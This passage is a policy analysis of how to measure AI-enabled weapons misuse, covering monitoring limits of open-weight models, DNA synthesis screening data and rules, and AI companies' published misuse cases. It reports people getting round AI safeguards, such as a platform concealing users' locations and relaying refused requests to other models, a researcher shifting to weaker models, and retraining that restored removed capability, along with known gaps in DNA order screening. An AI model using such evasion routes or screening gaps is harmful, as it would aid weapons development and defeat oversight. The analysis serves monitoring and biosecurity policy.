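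Developers can try to make a release safer, but few do. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Safeguards may also not last. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing capability by training the model further.

### Why company logs become less complete

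An AI company can search for suspicious requests only in conversations that pass through its own systems. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that cyberattackers can use open-weight models entirely offline, outside any oversight. The same is true in biology, because monitoring depends on where the model runs. Some people use open-weight models through hosting services that could keep logs, but those logs belong to other companies, which may not look for the same things.

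As open-weight models improve, company reports could show falling misuse while actual misuse rises. Suppose that 100 people seek help with biological weapons in one year, all using one company's models, and the company detects and reports half of them, or 50 cases. The next year 160 people do so, but half of them use downloaded models, which the company cannot monitor. It still detects half of the other 80 and reports 40 cases. Reported misuse has fallen by 20%, while actual misuse has risen by 60%.

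People who move offline to avoid monitoring may also be more dangerous than those who type incriminating questions into a public chatbot, because running a large model privately takes caution and skill. Company logs could therefore lose the most serious cases first, which would make malicious users look less competent than they are.

The open-weight lag indicates roughly how long companies can monitor nearly all use of a new capability. While only closed models have the capability, anyone using it must go through a company that can keep records. With a four-month lag, that period would end about four months after the first closed model gained the capability. Design tools that developers release freely from the start never have such a period, so monitoring has to begin later on the path to a weapon, when someone tries to turn a digital design into DNA.

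## Flagged orders for synthetic DNA

Most researchers who need synthetic DNA buy it from companies that make it to order. Someone trying to build a weapon may order from these companies at the materials stage, so they may notice an attempt that AI companies missed. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the US think tank IFP argues that DNA orders reveal more about intent than purchases of ordinary laboratory equipment do, because each order shows who the customer is and what they want to make.

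### How companies screen an order

Companies differ in the details, but screening usually has four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the danger of a pathogen or toxin.
2. The company checks the customer, for example by looking at their institution, their publications and lists of people under sanctions.
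3. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what the customer plans to do with it.
4. The company ships the order, refuses it, or refuses it and refers the customer to the authorities.

Software does the first step cheaply. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), the main cost is the skilled labour needed to review ambiguous sequences. Customer checks are expensive too. IFP cites a study in which they cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

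The steps produce separate counts of flags, refusals and referrals. The number of flags depends mostly on what the software recognises, the number of refusals on a company's judgement, and the number of referrals on its judgement that a refusal is not enough. Referrals are the most likely to involve malice, but they are also the rarest and depend most on company policy.

Companies seldom learn the outcome of a referral. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the usual division of labour, in which companies detect and refuse suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a bad actor is behind them. Companies therefore hold the number of flags and governments the number of true cases, and calculating the predictive value of a flag requires both.

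### Why most flags come from legitimate researchers

People who study pathogens have the most reason to order pathogen DNA. They develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments, and some need the sequences that screening software flags.

Other researchers trigger flags without working on a pathogen. Many genes in dangerous microbes do nothing harmful and have close relatives in harmless species. Laboratories also use parts of viruses, such as a genetic switch that turns other genes on. An order containing that switch can match a virus even if the customer is studying plants.

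A flag can correctly identify a dangerous sequence and still be a false positive for anyone looking for weapon makers. Better software can reduce mistaken matches, but only a check on the customer can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who orders the same gene.

### The published figures

The most detailed public figures found come from SecureDNA, a screening system that its developers ran on anonymised orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports the results.

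| Result of the comparison | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| Match found only in unregulated sequences, not flagged | 2.6% |
| Match with a part that laboratories commonly use | 0.45% |
| Other match with a controlled organism or human virus | 0.85% |

The last row represents about 1,300 sequences. More than half of them (0.455% of the whole sample) came from unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several companies had asked to have the system report. Another 0.133% were harmless genes from regulated microbes. The remaining sequences, about 0.26% of the sample or roughly 400, are not evidence of malice either. The orders were anonymous, so the developers could examine only what customers had ordered.

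About 6 million of the sample's 67 million DNA letters served as a control because they encoded digital data, which some companies store in DNA. Any match there would have been a coincidence, and SecureDNA flagged none. Every gene it rejected was closely related to the hazard it matched. These results suggest that random error contributes little to the flag rate, but the developers were testing their own system.

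Many of the flagged sequences seemed to come from customers who each ordered many variants of one gene. After accounting for this, the preprint of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) estimated that the software would initially reject fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

That is at most 36,500 a year. If ten of them were malicious, a number chosen only for illustration, about one rejection in 3,650 would be a true alarm. IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis companies in the world, so the average company would have to check one such order every two days. Reviewers could examine each order properly, which would be impossible with the million flags in the earlier chatbot company example.

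SecureDNA's figures are a snapshot, and an initial rejection by software is not a final refusal by a company. No company, consortium or government appears to have published a regular series of flags, refusals or reports to law enforcement. Part of the reason is that US companies had no duty to create one. As NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) explains, federal guidance suggested reporting worrying orders to the FBI, but the law did not require a company to do anything about them. (NSCEB is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress.)

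A usable series would need at least the following for each period:

- the number of orders, sequences and customers that companies screened, and the number they did not screen;
- flags, sorted by the type of match and the version of the software and hazard list;
- refusals and the reasons for them;
- referrals to the authorities;
- what investigators eventually concluded.

The last item would have almost no entries for the most serious cases. IFP knows of no one who has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Investigators might still confirm lesser offences, such as using a false identity.

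### Three harmless ways to double the flags

Suppose a country's DNA companies receive 1,000,000 orders in one year and flag 10,000 of them, which is close to SecureDNA's rate. Five orders are malicious, and the software flags all five. The next year there are again five malicious orders, but the number of flags doubles. The table shows three possible causes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2: more orders | Year 2: longer hazard list | Year 2: new software |
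|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share flagged | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Flags using the old list and current software | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags using the old list and old software | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious orders | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The total number of orders is enough to identify the first cause, because the share flagged stays at 1%. To tell the other two apart, companies would have to rescreen the second year's orders, first with the old list and then with the old software as well. They can do this only if they have kept the sequences and both versions of the system, not just the annual total of flags.

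In practice, several changes are likely to happen at the same time. If orders grew by 25% and a longer screening list raised the flag rate by 60%, the number of flags would double (1.25 × 1.6 = 2).

If malicious orders doubled from five to ten, the increase would be too small to notice among 10,000 flags, as in the chatbot company example. Counting referrals would help, but perhaps not enough. If reviewers narrowed the 10,000 flags to 20 referrals that included all five malicious orders, a doubling would raise the total to 25, and chance alone would typically move a count of 20 by four or five.

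SecureDNA's flag rate for the same orders could vary about threefold depending on its settings. The rate was 0.85% with the extra alerts that companies requested for unregulated human viruses, and it would fall to about 0.4% without them. With both those alerts and alerts for commonly used laboratory parts, it would be 1.3%.

US screening guidance has broadened since 2010. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, compares two editions. The 2010 edition advised companies to look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. The later edition, from the US health department (HHS 2023), recommends a window of 50 nucleotides, covers RNA and single-stranded DNA, and extends the hazard definition to all sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. HHS wants companies to adopt the wider definition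 as knowledge and methods improve. The number of orders flagged by a company that follows this advice will rise gradually for years, so analysts will have no single date at which to correct for the change.

Two companies could also receive identical orders, follow reasonable procedures and report different numbers of flagged orders because their matching rules differ. Under one method, the software considers only the closest match in a database. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening group, instead agreed to have a person assess the complete list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

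AI also makes the trend harder to interpret because it can increase flagged orders from legitimate customers. Researchers who use design tools may order hundreds of variants of a protein to find one that works, and if the protein comes from a pathogen, each variant can trigger a flag. One productive vaccine laboratory could then cause what looks like a surge in dangerous orders. Counting customers as well as sequences would show that the flags came from a single laboratory.

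### What screening misses

A low number of flags is reassuring only if companies screen most orders and recognise most of the dangerous ones. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The consortium tests a company's screening when the company joins but does not require later tests. Its members include several of the largest companies, so they handle a disproportionately large share of orders, but nobody publishes that share.

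IFP reports that authorised tests, in which people place harmless orders to see how many a company catches, have found gaps in screening. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, a weakness that companies had reduced with updates before publication. Such updates improve the indicator, but they also mean that figures for flagged orders from before and after an update are not directly comparable.

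IFP proposes that by 2030, more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second target applies to the companies that screen, and a malicious customer picks a company at random, the chance of a flag would be about 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If only 30% of companies screened, it would be 27%. Raising the share from 30% to 80% would therefore multiply flags from malicious customers by almost 2.7, even if those customers behaved exactly as before.

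NSCEB expects screening to work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated people, because capable groups could make DNA themselves. Missed cases would therefore come disproportionately from capable groups, which seriously limits the indicator's coverage. This limit matters less for detecting whether chatbots are encouraging more novices to attempt dangerous work, because companies are most likely to notice novices' orders. The indicator would be much less useful for assessing what AI adds for a state or a trained team.

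Even a confirmed malicious order would not show that AI was involved. The order contains a sequence and a customer's details, and the same sequence could come from a chatbot, a design tool or a published paper.

### Patterns worth more than a single flag

Reviewers can learn more from what a customer does over time than from one match.

| Pattern | Why it could matter | A possible innocent explanation | Records needed |
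|---|---|---|---|
| Another attempt after a refusal | The customer is persistent and knows the order is sensitive | The customer has since obtained the right paperwork | Refused orders, linked to the customer |
| A failed identity check | The person or institution may be false | A new company or student has no track record | Number of customers checked and reasons for failure |
| An order unrelated to the customer's stated work | The stated purpose may be a cover | The laboratory has started a new project | Stated purposes and previous orders |
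| Related orders at several companies | The customer may be avoiding attention | The customer is comparing prices or replacing a late delivery | Customers and orders in a form that companies can compare |

Counts of these patterns need to be compared with the number of customers checked too, since cheap AI-assisted checks could let a company verify far more customers. New rules can also cause failed checks, because a small firm that has bought DNA for years without a formal check might lack the documents its supplier suddenly requires.

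Repeat attempts after a refusal are probably the most useful pattern a single company can track. A refused customer can explain the order, and most legitimate researchers have an employer or biosafety officer who can vouch for them. A customer who instead tries again under a different name gives the company a second reason for suspicion, independent of the sequence-matching software. No public figures show how often this happens.

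Companies that work separately cannot see the last pattern. If one person places an order with each of three companies, one may ship it, another may ask for more information and the third may refuse, and none of them will know about the other two orders. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, argue that for some sequences, a reviewer needs to consider the other sequences in the same order and in other orders. A company can do this for its own customers, but doing it across the industry requires companies to share information.

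National totals can also count one person's attempt several times. If someone tries five companies and all five report a refusal, the total rises by five, while a person who gives up after the first refusal adds only one. Unless analysts can recognise the same customer across companies, they could mistake persistence by a few people for an increase in the number of people trying.

### Proposals for shared reporting

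Screening services are the simplest candidates for a central body to link these records because, as AEI notes, some already handle all sequence and customer screening for the companies that hire them. A service with many clients could notice related orders without the clients contacting one another. The United States also has a Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center, listed in EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). In other industries, such centres let competing companies warn each other about threats.

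The nonprofit Sentinel Bio plans to look beyond DNA orders and combine signs of misuse from several parts of the biological supply chain, including contract laboratories. It also plans to develop ways of passing these signs to law enforcement (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Combining sources could help show whether an odd purchase is isolated or part of a series.

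The *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, carried by the biotechnology news outlet GEN, calls for companies to store orders and sequence data so that investigators can trace a threat that escaped the initial screening. Analysts could also use these records to rescreen old orders with new software, as the worked example requires.

Trade secrets give companies a strong reason to resist sharing their orders. A drug developer's order may reveal a product that it has not yet patented, and a shared database of orders would attract thieves and competitors. SecureDNA's developers have tried to solve part of this problem with cryptography that lets a company check a sequence without disclosing it. But the better a system hides the contents of orders, the harder it is to notice that two orders are related. Sharing only refused orders would expose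 far less, though it would miss related orders that companies had approved.

The records would also raise privacy concerns, because most people in them would be innocent. A researcher whose paperwork failed at one company could come under suspicion at every supplier, with no obvious way to correct the record. Rules could limit who sees a name and how long it stays in the system, and set the evidence a company needs before adding it.

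Companies also face legal risks whether or not they share information about flagged orders. A customer might sue over a false report, while victims of an attack might sue a company that received a warning and shipped the order anyway. Competitors that exchange information about customers may worry about antitrust law. Legal protection for good-faith reports would reduce these fears, but if it were too broad, companies might report every flag to protect themselves and overwhelm investigators with harmless cases.

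Publishing results by company would also show attackers which companies screen orders. IFP argues that attackers should remain unsure of this, because the uncertainty deters them even when coverage is incomplete. National totals would preserve the uncertainty and still show a trend.

### Screening rules in December 2026

The US government replaced its 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026, after an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that people and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

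To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. The screening service must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier must report concerns it could not resolve. NIST will standardise the reporting procedures, maintain the hazard list and test suppliers and screening services.

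These duties could produce the first useful national data. Screening services would report how many orders were flagged, and suppliers would report the smaller number that remained flagged after review. Eight years of records could allow past orders to be rescreened if the records include the sequences. NIST's tests could show how the sensitivity of screening changes from year to year.

NTI says the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and suppliers do not have to screen private customers. NIST's work also depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who doubts that the money is certain and notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. In its account, NTI mentions no duty to publish totals, so outsiders might never see the data.

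The changeover will also distort the early figures. The 2024 framework had scheduled a stricter standard for 13 October 2026, and the Center for Health Security (2025) had told suppliers to expect a change from the 200-nucleotide window on that date. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described a shift from checking whether sequences resemble known hazards to checking for dangerous functions, and noted on 2 October that the promised guidance had still not appeared. The new policy came about three weeks after the deadline. Companies may have changed their software at different times and in different ways during late 2026, and more of them will start reporting during 2027. The first full calendar year under stable rules would be 2028.

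Congress could widen the coverage. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, is also pending. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

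Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis business, makes the industry's case for such a law in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He argues that companies that screen orders lose business to competitors that don't. He also prefers a federal law to separate state rules such as California's proposed Assembly Bill 1864. Separate rules would also make counts of flagged orders harder to compare, since each state could define a flag differently.

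The UK and the EU were further from producing data. In June 2026, IFP wrote that mandatory screening was a priority of the UK's biological security strategy and a core security provision of the EU's proposed Biotech Act, but that governments had not yet implemented mandates. Neither measure appears to have become binding since.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Data it could produce |
|---|---|---|
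| US national policy | Issued; full force in October 2027 | Flags and unresolved concerns from suppliers to federally funded research |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending | Similar data for the whole US market, if the final law includes reporting and records |
| UK screening plans | No binding requirement found | None yet |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | None yet |

US rules may influence companies abroad before their own governments act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to the US market to encourage screening elsewhere. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. But only about a quarter of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, compared with 33% in China and 11% in the EU. Foreign companies that sell to federally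 funded American laboratories may report some orders to US authorities, but their other sales might not be counted in any national total.

Of these measures, a US law covering every supplier would produce the most complete data, but the November policy is the only one likely to produce any soon. The policy's value as an indicator depends on whether federal authorities take the inexpensive step of publishing annual totals of orders, flags and referrals, along with the version of the hazard list used for screening.

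## What AI companies see in their users' requests

An AI company may be able to spot a would-be weapon maker who is still asking questions, months before a DNA company would learn of that person from an order. Outsiders cannot normally read those conversations, so company records are a rare source of evidence about attempts at the intent and knowledge stages. The public learns what these records contain from the companies' own reports and from journalists with inside sources.

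### How companies find misuse

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence, including those developing weapons. Automated systems scan conversations and account behaviour using classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation alongside the user's other activity, because a message that looks harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern.

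A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

At Anthropic, a biology classifier can block a request, and the company's threat intelligence team may then investigate the account. The team also searches for misuse that the classifier missed.

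The number of conversations limits what share of them people can review. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. A classifier that wrongly flagged one request in a million would produce 2,500 false flags daily. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 52 people working eight-hour days.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

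Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

| Subject of the research | How the user used Claude | How the biology classifier responded |
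|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Sought help with a grant application, and later got editorial help with research documents | Blocked the application but did not stop the later editing |
| How avian influenza adapts to mammals | Planned studies, analysed data and edited text over several weeks | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the user relied on Anthropic's weakest ones |
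| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Venom toxins | Built a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Worked on several projects and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

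The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The applicants wanted to identify mutations that enhance the virus. This work could help develop vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

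Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform concealed its users' locations and the content of their requests. It sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Anthropic infers from the later documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

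Anthropic could not establish that any of the five projects was meant to produce a weapon. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya work: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

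Even the scientists might not know that their work is for a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Hiding a location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude for any purpose. It is harder to explain why the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The researcher may have been trying to hide dangerous work, but scientists also conceal details to protect unpublished results.

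The published evidence supports the claim that scientists linked to states of concern are covertly using Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, was less cautious than Anthropic and went further than this evidence. Volz reports that he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

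The cases also provide little evidence about uplift. Anthropic judged that its weakest models gave the influenza researcher mainly clerical help. Claude contributed more to the orthopoxvirus application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That probably saved the applicant time, but nobody knows how good the application would have been without AI.

### A missile programme in Yemen

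Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. One concerned long-range missiles, which could in principle carry nuclear, chemical or biological warheads. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance and control software for its weapons. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes that the context makes clear it is the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

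The group used several instances of Claude at once in place of human software engineers. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and the 2,000-kilometre range was only a goal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

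Intent is much clearer in this case than in the biology cases. Few people outside a weapons programme need guidance software for a ballistic missile, and the questions about a failed launch linked the conversations to physical work. Governments and UN panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic could see the engineering while it was under way. But Anthropic treats the programme as conventional, so the case is evidence about a possible delivery system, not a weapon of mass destruction.

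### The ChatGPT users who asked about weapons

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The requests followed an upgrade to the chatbot in summer 2025. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

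*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI apparently told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Someone who wants to poison one person is dangerous but is not seeking a weapon of mass destruction, so "hundreds" probably overstates how many users were seeking one.

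One user asked how to make the toxin ricin and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents, according to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary of the article. OpenAI presumably judged that the threat was not credible or not imminent, but the available summaries do not explain its decision. More generally, the Journal said it was unclear whether people were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbot's limits.

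OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them before release. It said it had built a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons. It also said it reports conversations to the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that people sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

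OpenAI's policy on referring users to the police was already under pressure. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to an account that the company had banned before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI published its account of its safety procedures a few days after the apology. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier policy, which allowed reviewers to contact the police about someone who posed an imminent threat. The April document still required an imminent threat but described the criteria as flexible, because a user may not state the target, means and timing of an attack.

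On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also promised regular reports on community safety and said ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Bot Mutiny mentions no change to the threshold for contacting the police.

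That threshold works best when a user announces a plan. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* reported the arrest of a man after OpenAI flagged conversations in which he threatened to kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. A biological weapon may take months or years to develop, so the danger is seldom imminent while the user is still asking questions. A company that waits for an imminent threat loses much of the lead time that makes its records valuable.

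### Problems with the published numbers

The companies have released only a few figures, and each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundreds" of ChatGPT users | People who asked about biological weapons or poisons | The exact number, the period and the split between weapons and poisons |
| More than 200 OpenAI referrals in a quarter | Referrals to law enforcement | The share that involved weapons of mass destruction, and figures for earlier quarters |
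| Five Anthropic biology cases | Examples that the company chose to publish | The number of cases it investigated |
| About 35 research efforts in 30 days | Projects that Anthropic linked to "adversarial state institutions" | The number with serious potential for misuse |

Even the period covered by "hundreds" is uncertain, so nobody can calculate a rate. Pearl places the requests in summer 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says people had been making them since then.

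The requests could come from a novelist who wants a realistic plot, a journalist or safety researcher testing the chatbot, or a toxicologist who needs the answer for work. An offender can pretend to be any of them. Anthropic observes that open statements of malicious intent often come from less sophisticated users, because capable ones know that companies are watching. A company that counted only people who said they wanted to cause harm would have fewer false positives but would miss many of the most capable offenders.

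*ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* reports that some laboratory employees told the Journal that requests about mass-casualty attacks were increasing. Publicity or growth in the number of users could explain the increase. If one user in a million tried a question about bioweapons after reading the Journal's story, a service with 500 million users would receive such questions from 500 more people, possibly more than the "hundreds" in the story.

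Companies also keep changing how they detect and respond to misuse. In 2025, OpenAI introduced its system for finding possible bioweapon developers. That autumn it lowered its risk rating for GPT-5, and executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has released models with stricter biology safeguards and added classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Each change could have altered the number of flags.

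OpenAI's plan to end some conversations automatically could also reduce the number of confirmed cases, even if the number of dangerous users doesn't fall. If a chat ends before the user reveals a target or a plan, reviewers will have less evidence to confirm the threat.

How Anthropic chose its cases also limits what readers can conclude from them. The company describes the cases in its report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. All five biology cases involved people evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the 35 research efforts came from a search of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Such a search will mostly find professional scientists, so the results cannot show whether novices or unaffiliated extremists are also using Claude to seek weapons.

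A count of bans by official reason would have a similar problem. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for violating its rules on where people may use Claude, so their accounts might appear under regional violations rather than biological misuse.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. One person can open many accounts, and the account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, so Anthropic's records may include some people who believed they were using a different chatbot.

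Company records are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that malicious users may use different AI models at different points in their work, so each company may see only a fragment. People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no company records. The influenza researcher's reliance on Anthropic's weakest models shows that strong safeguards can push activity to the same company's other models.

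Outsiders know little about how many dangerous users the companies catch. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that, in covert tests published in November 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained feasible plans for attacks with explosives or on the power grid from four leading chatbots. It also reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended.

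Company reports are most reliable as evidence that a type of misuse exists. One well-documented case is enough to show that a missile programme has used a chatbot to write guidance software, but because companies choose which cases to publish, even a dozen would not show whether the practice was becoming more common.

### Privacy and mandatory reporting

US law does not generally require AI companies to report users who ask about biological weapons or poisons, so each company decides when to contact the authorities. IBTimes UK reports that companies argue this flexibility lets them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research, and that Senator Maggie Hassan has called for illegal activity to be reported to law enforcement.

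One argument for mandatory reporting is that a ban may not stop a determined user. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and someone banned from ChatGPT can try another chatbot. Unlike an AI company, police can interview a suspect, examine purchases or obtain a search warrant. A legal duty would also limit the discretion of companies that might prefer to avoid embarrassing publicity. If the law defined what to report, figures from different companies would be easier to compare.

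The main privacy objection is that almost everyone who asks a chatbot about a poison is probably harmless. People also discuss their illnesses, fears and violent fantasies with chatbots, expecting nobody else to read the conversations. A mistaken report could lead the police to investigate a crime writer or a distressed teenager. As with DNA orders, companies might also report every flagged request to protect themselves.

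Reporting could also seriously harm users abroad, including scientists whose governments might punish them for using a foreign chatbot. Anthropic did not identify the researchers in its report because doing so could put them at risk.

Mandatory reporting could weaken the indicator too, because cautious offenders would be among the first to move to services or downloaded models that nobody monitors.

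Reports of child sexual abuse material show that companies can report misuse on a large scale. US law requires online services to report apparent cases they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. But that material is illegal in itself, and hash-matching can recognise known images, whereas asking how a toxin works is usually legal and the danger depends on who is asking and why.

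A narrower duty to report would answer many of the objections. Companies could be required to report a user only after trained investigators had found specific evidence that the user was trying to obtain a weapon capable of mass casualties, whether or not an attack was imminent. This would give authorities more time to act than OpenAI's current threshold does, and keep most curious users out of police files. Companies would still have to make difficult judgements about dual-use research, and Anthropic's five cases show that even a long investigation may not settle them.

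The case for requiring companies to publish statistics is stronger. Totals can be grouped so that they don't identify anyone, and they would be enough to track a trend. Companies would need to keep some records to produce them, which conflicts with promises to certain customers not to store their conversations. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse.

### What companies could publish

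A useful disclosure would report flags per million users, confirmed cases, referrals and every change in how the company produced those figures. The table shows invented figures for one company over two six-month periods and covers only users flagged over weapons of mass destruction.

| Measure | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 700 million |
| Flagged users | 50,000 | 91,000 |
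| Flagged users per million | 100 | 130 |
| Flagged users per million, using the old classifier | 100 | 102 |
| Confirmed cases | 40 | 44 |
| Confirmed cases per 100 million users | 8 | 6.3 |
| Referrals | 8 | 15 |
| Referrals under the old criteria | 8 | 9 |

The number of flagged users rises by 82%. Adjusting for the number of users reduces the increase to 30%, and using the same classifier in both periods reduces it to 2%. Confirmed cases rise by 10% but fall by about a fifth relative to the number of users. Referrals almost double, mainly because the company has lowered its threshold for contacting the police.

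The company could measure the effect of a new classifier by running it alongside the old one for several weeks and publishing both rates. This would not require a large archive of old conversations. The company should also say when it changed its models, refusal rules and referral criteria.

"Confirmed" needs a strict definition, such as an investigator's written finding that the user was trying to obtain a weapon. Companies should count known testers and unresolved dual-use research separately. Under this definition, Anthropic's five biology cases would count as unresolved. Companies should also state how many investigations remain open, because a backlog would make recent figures too low.

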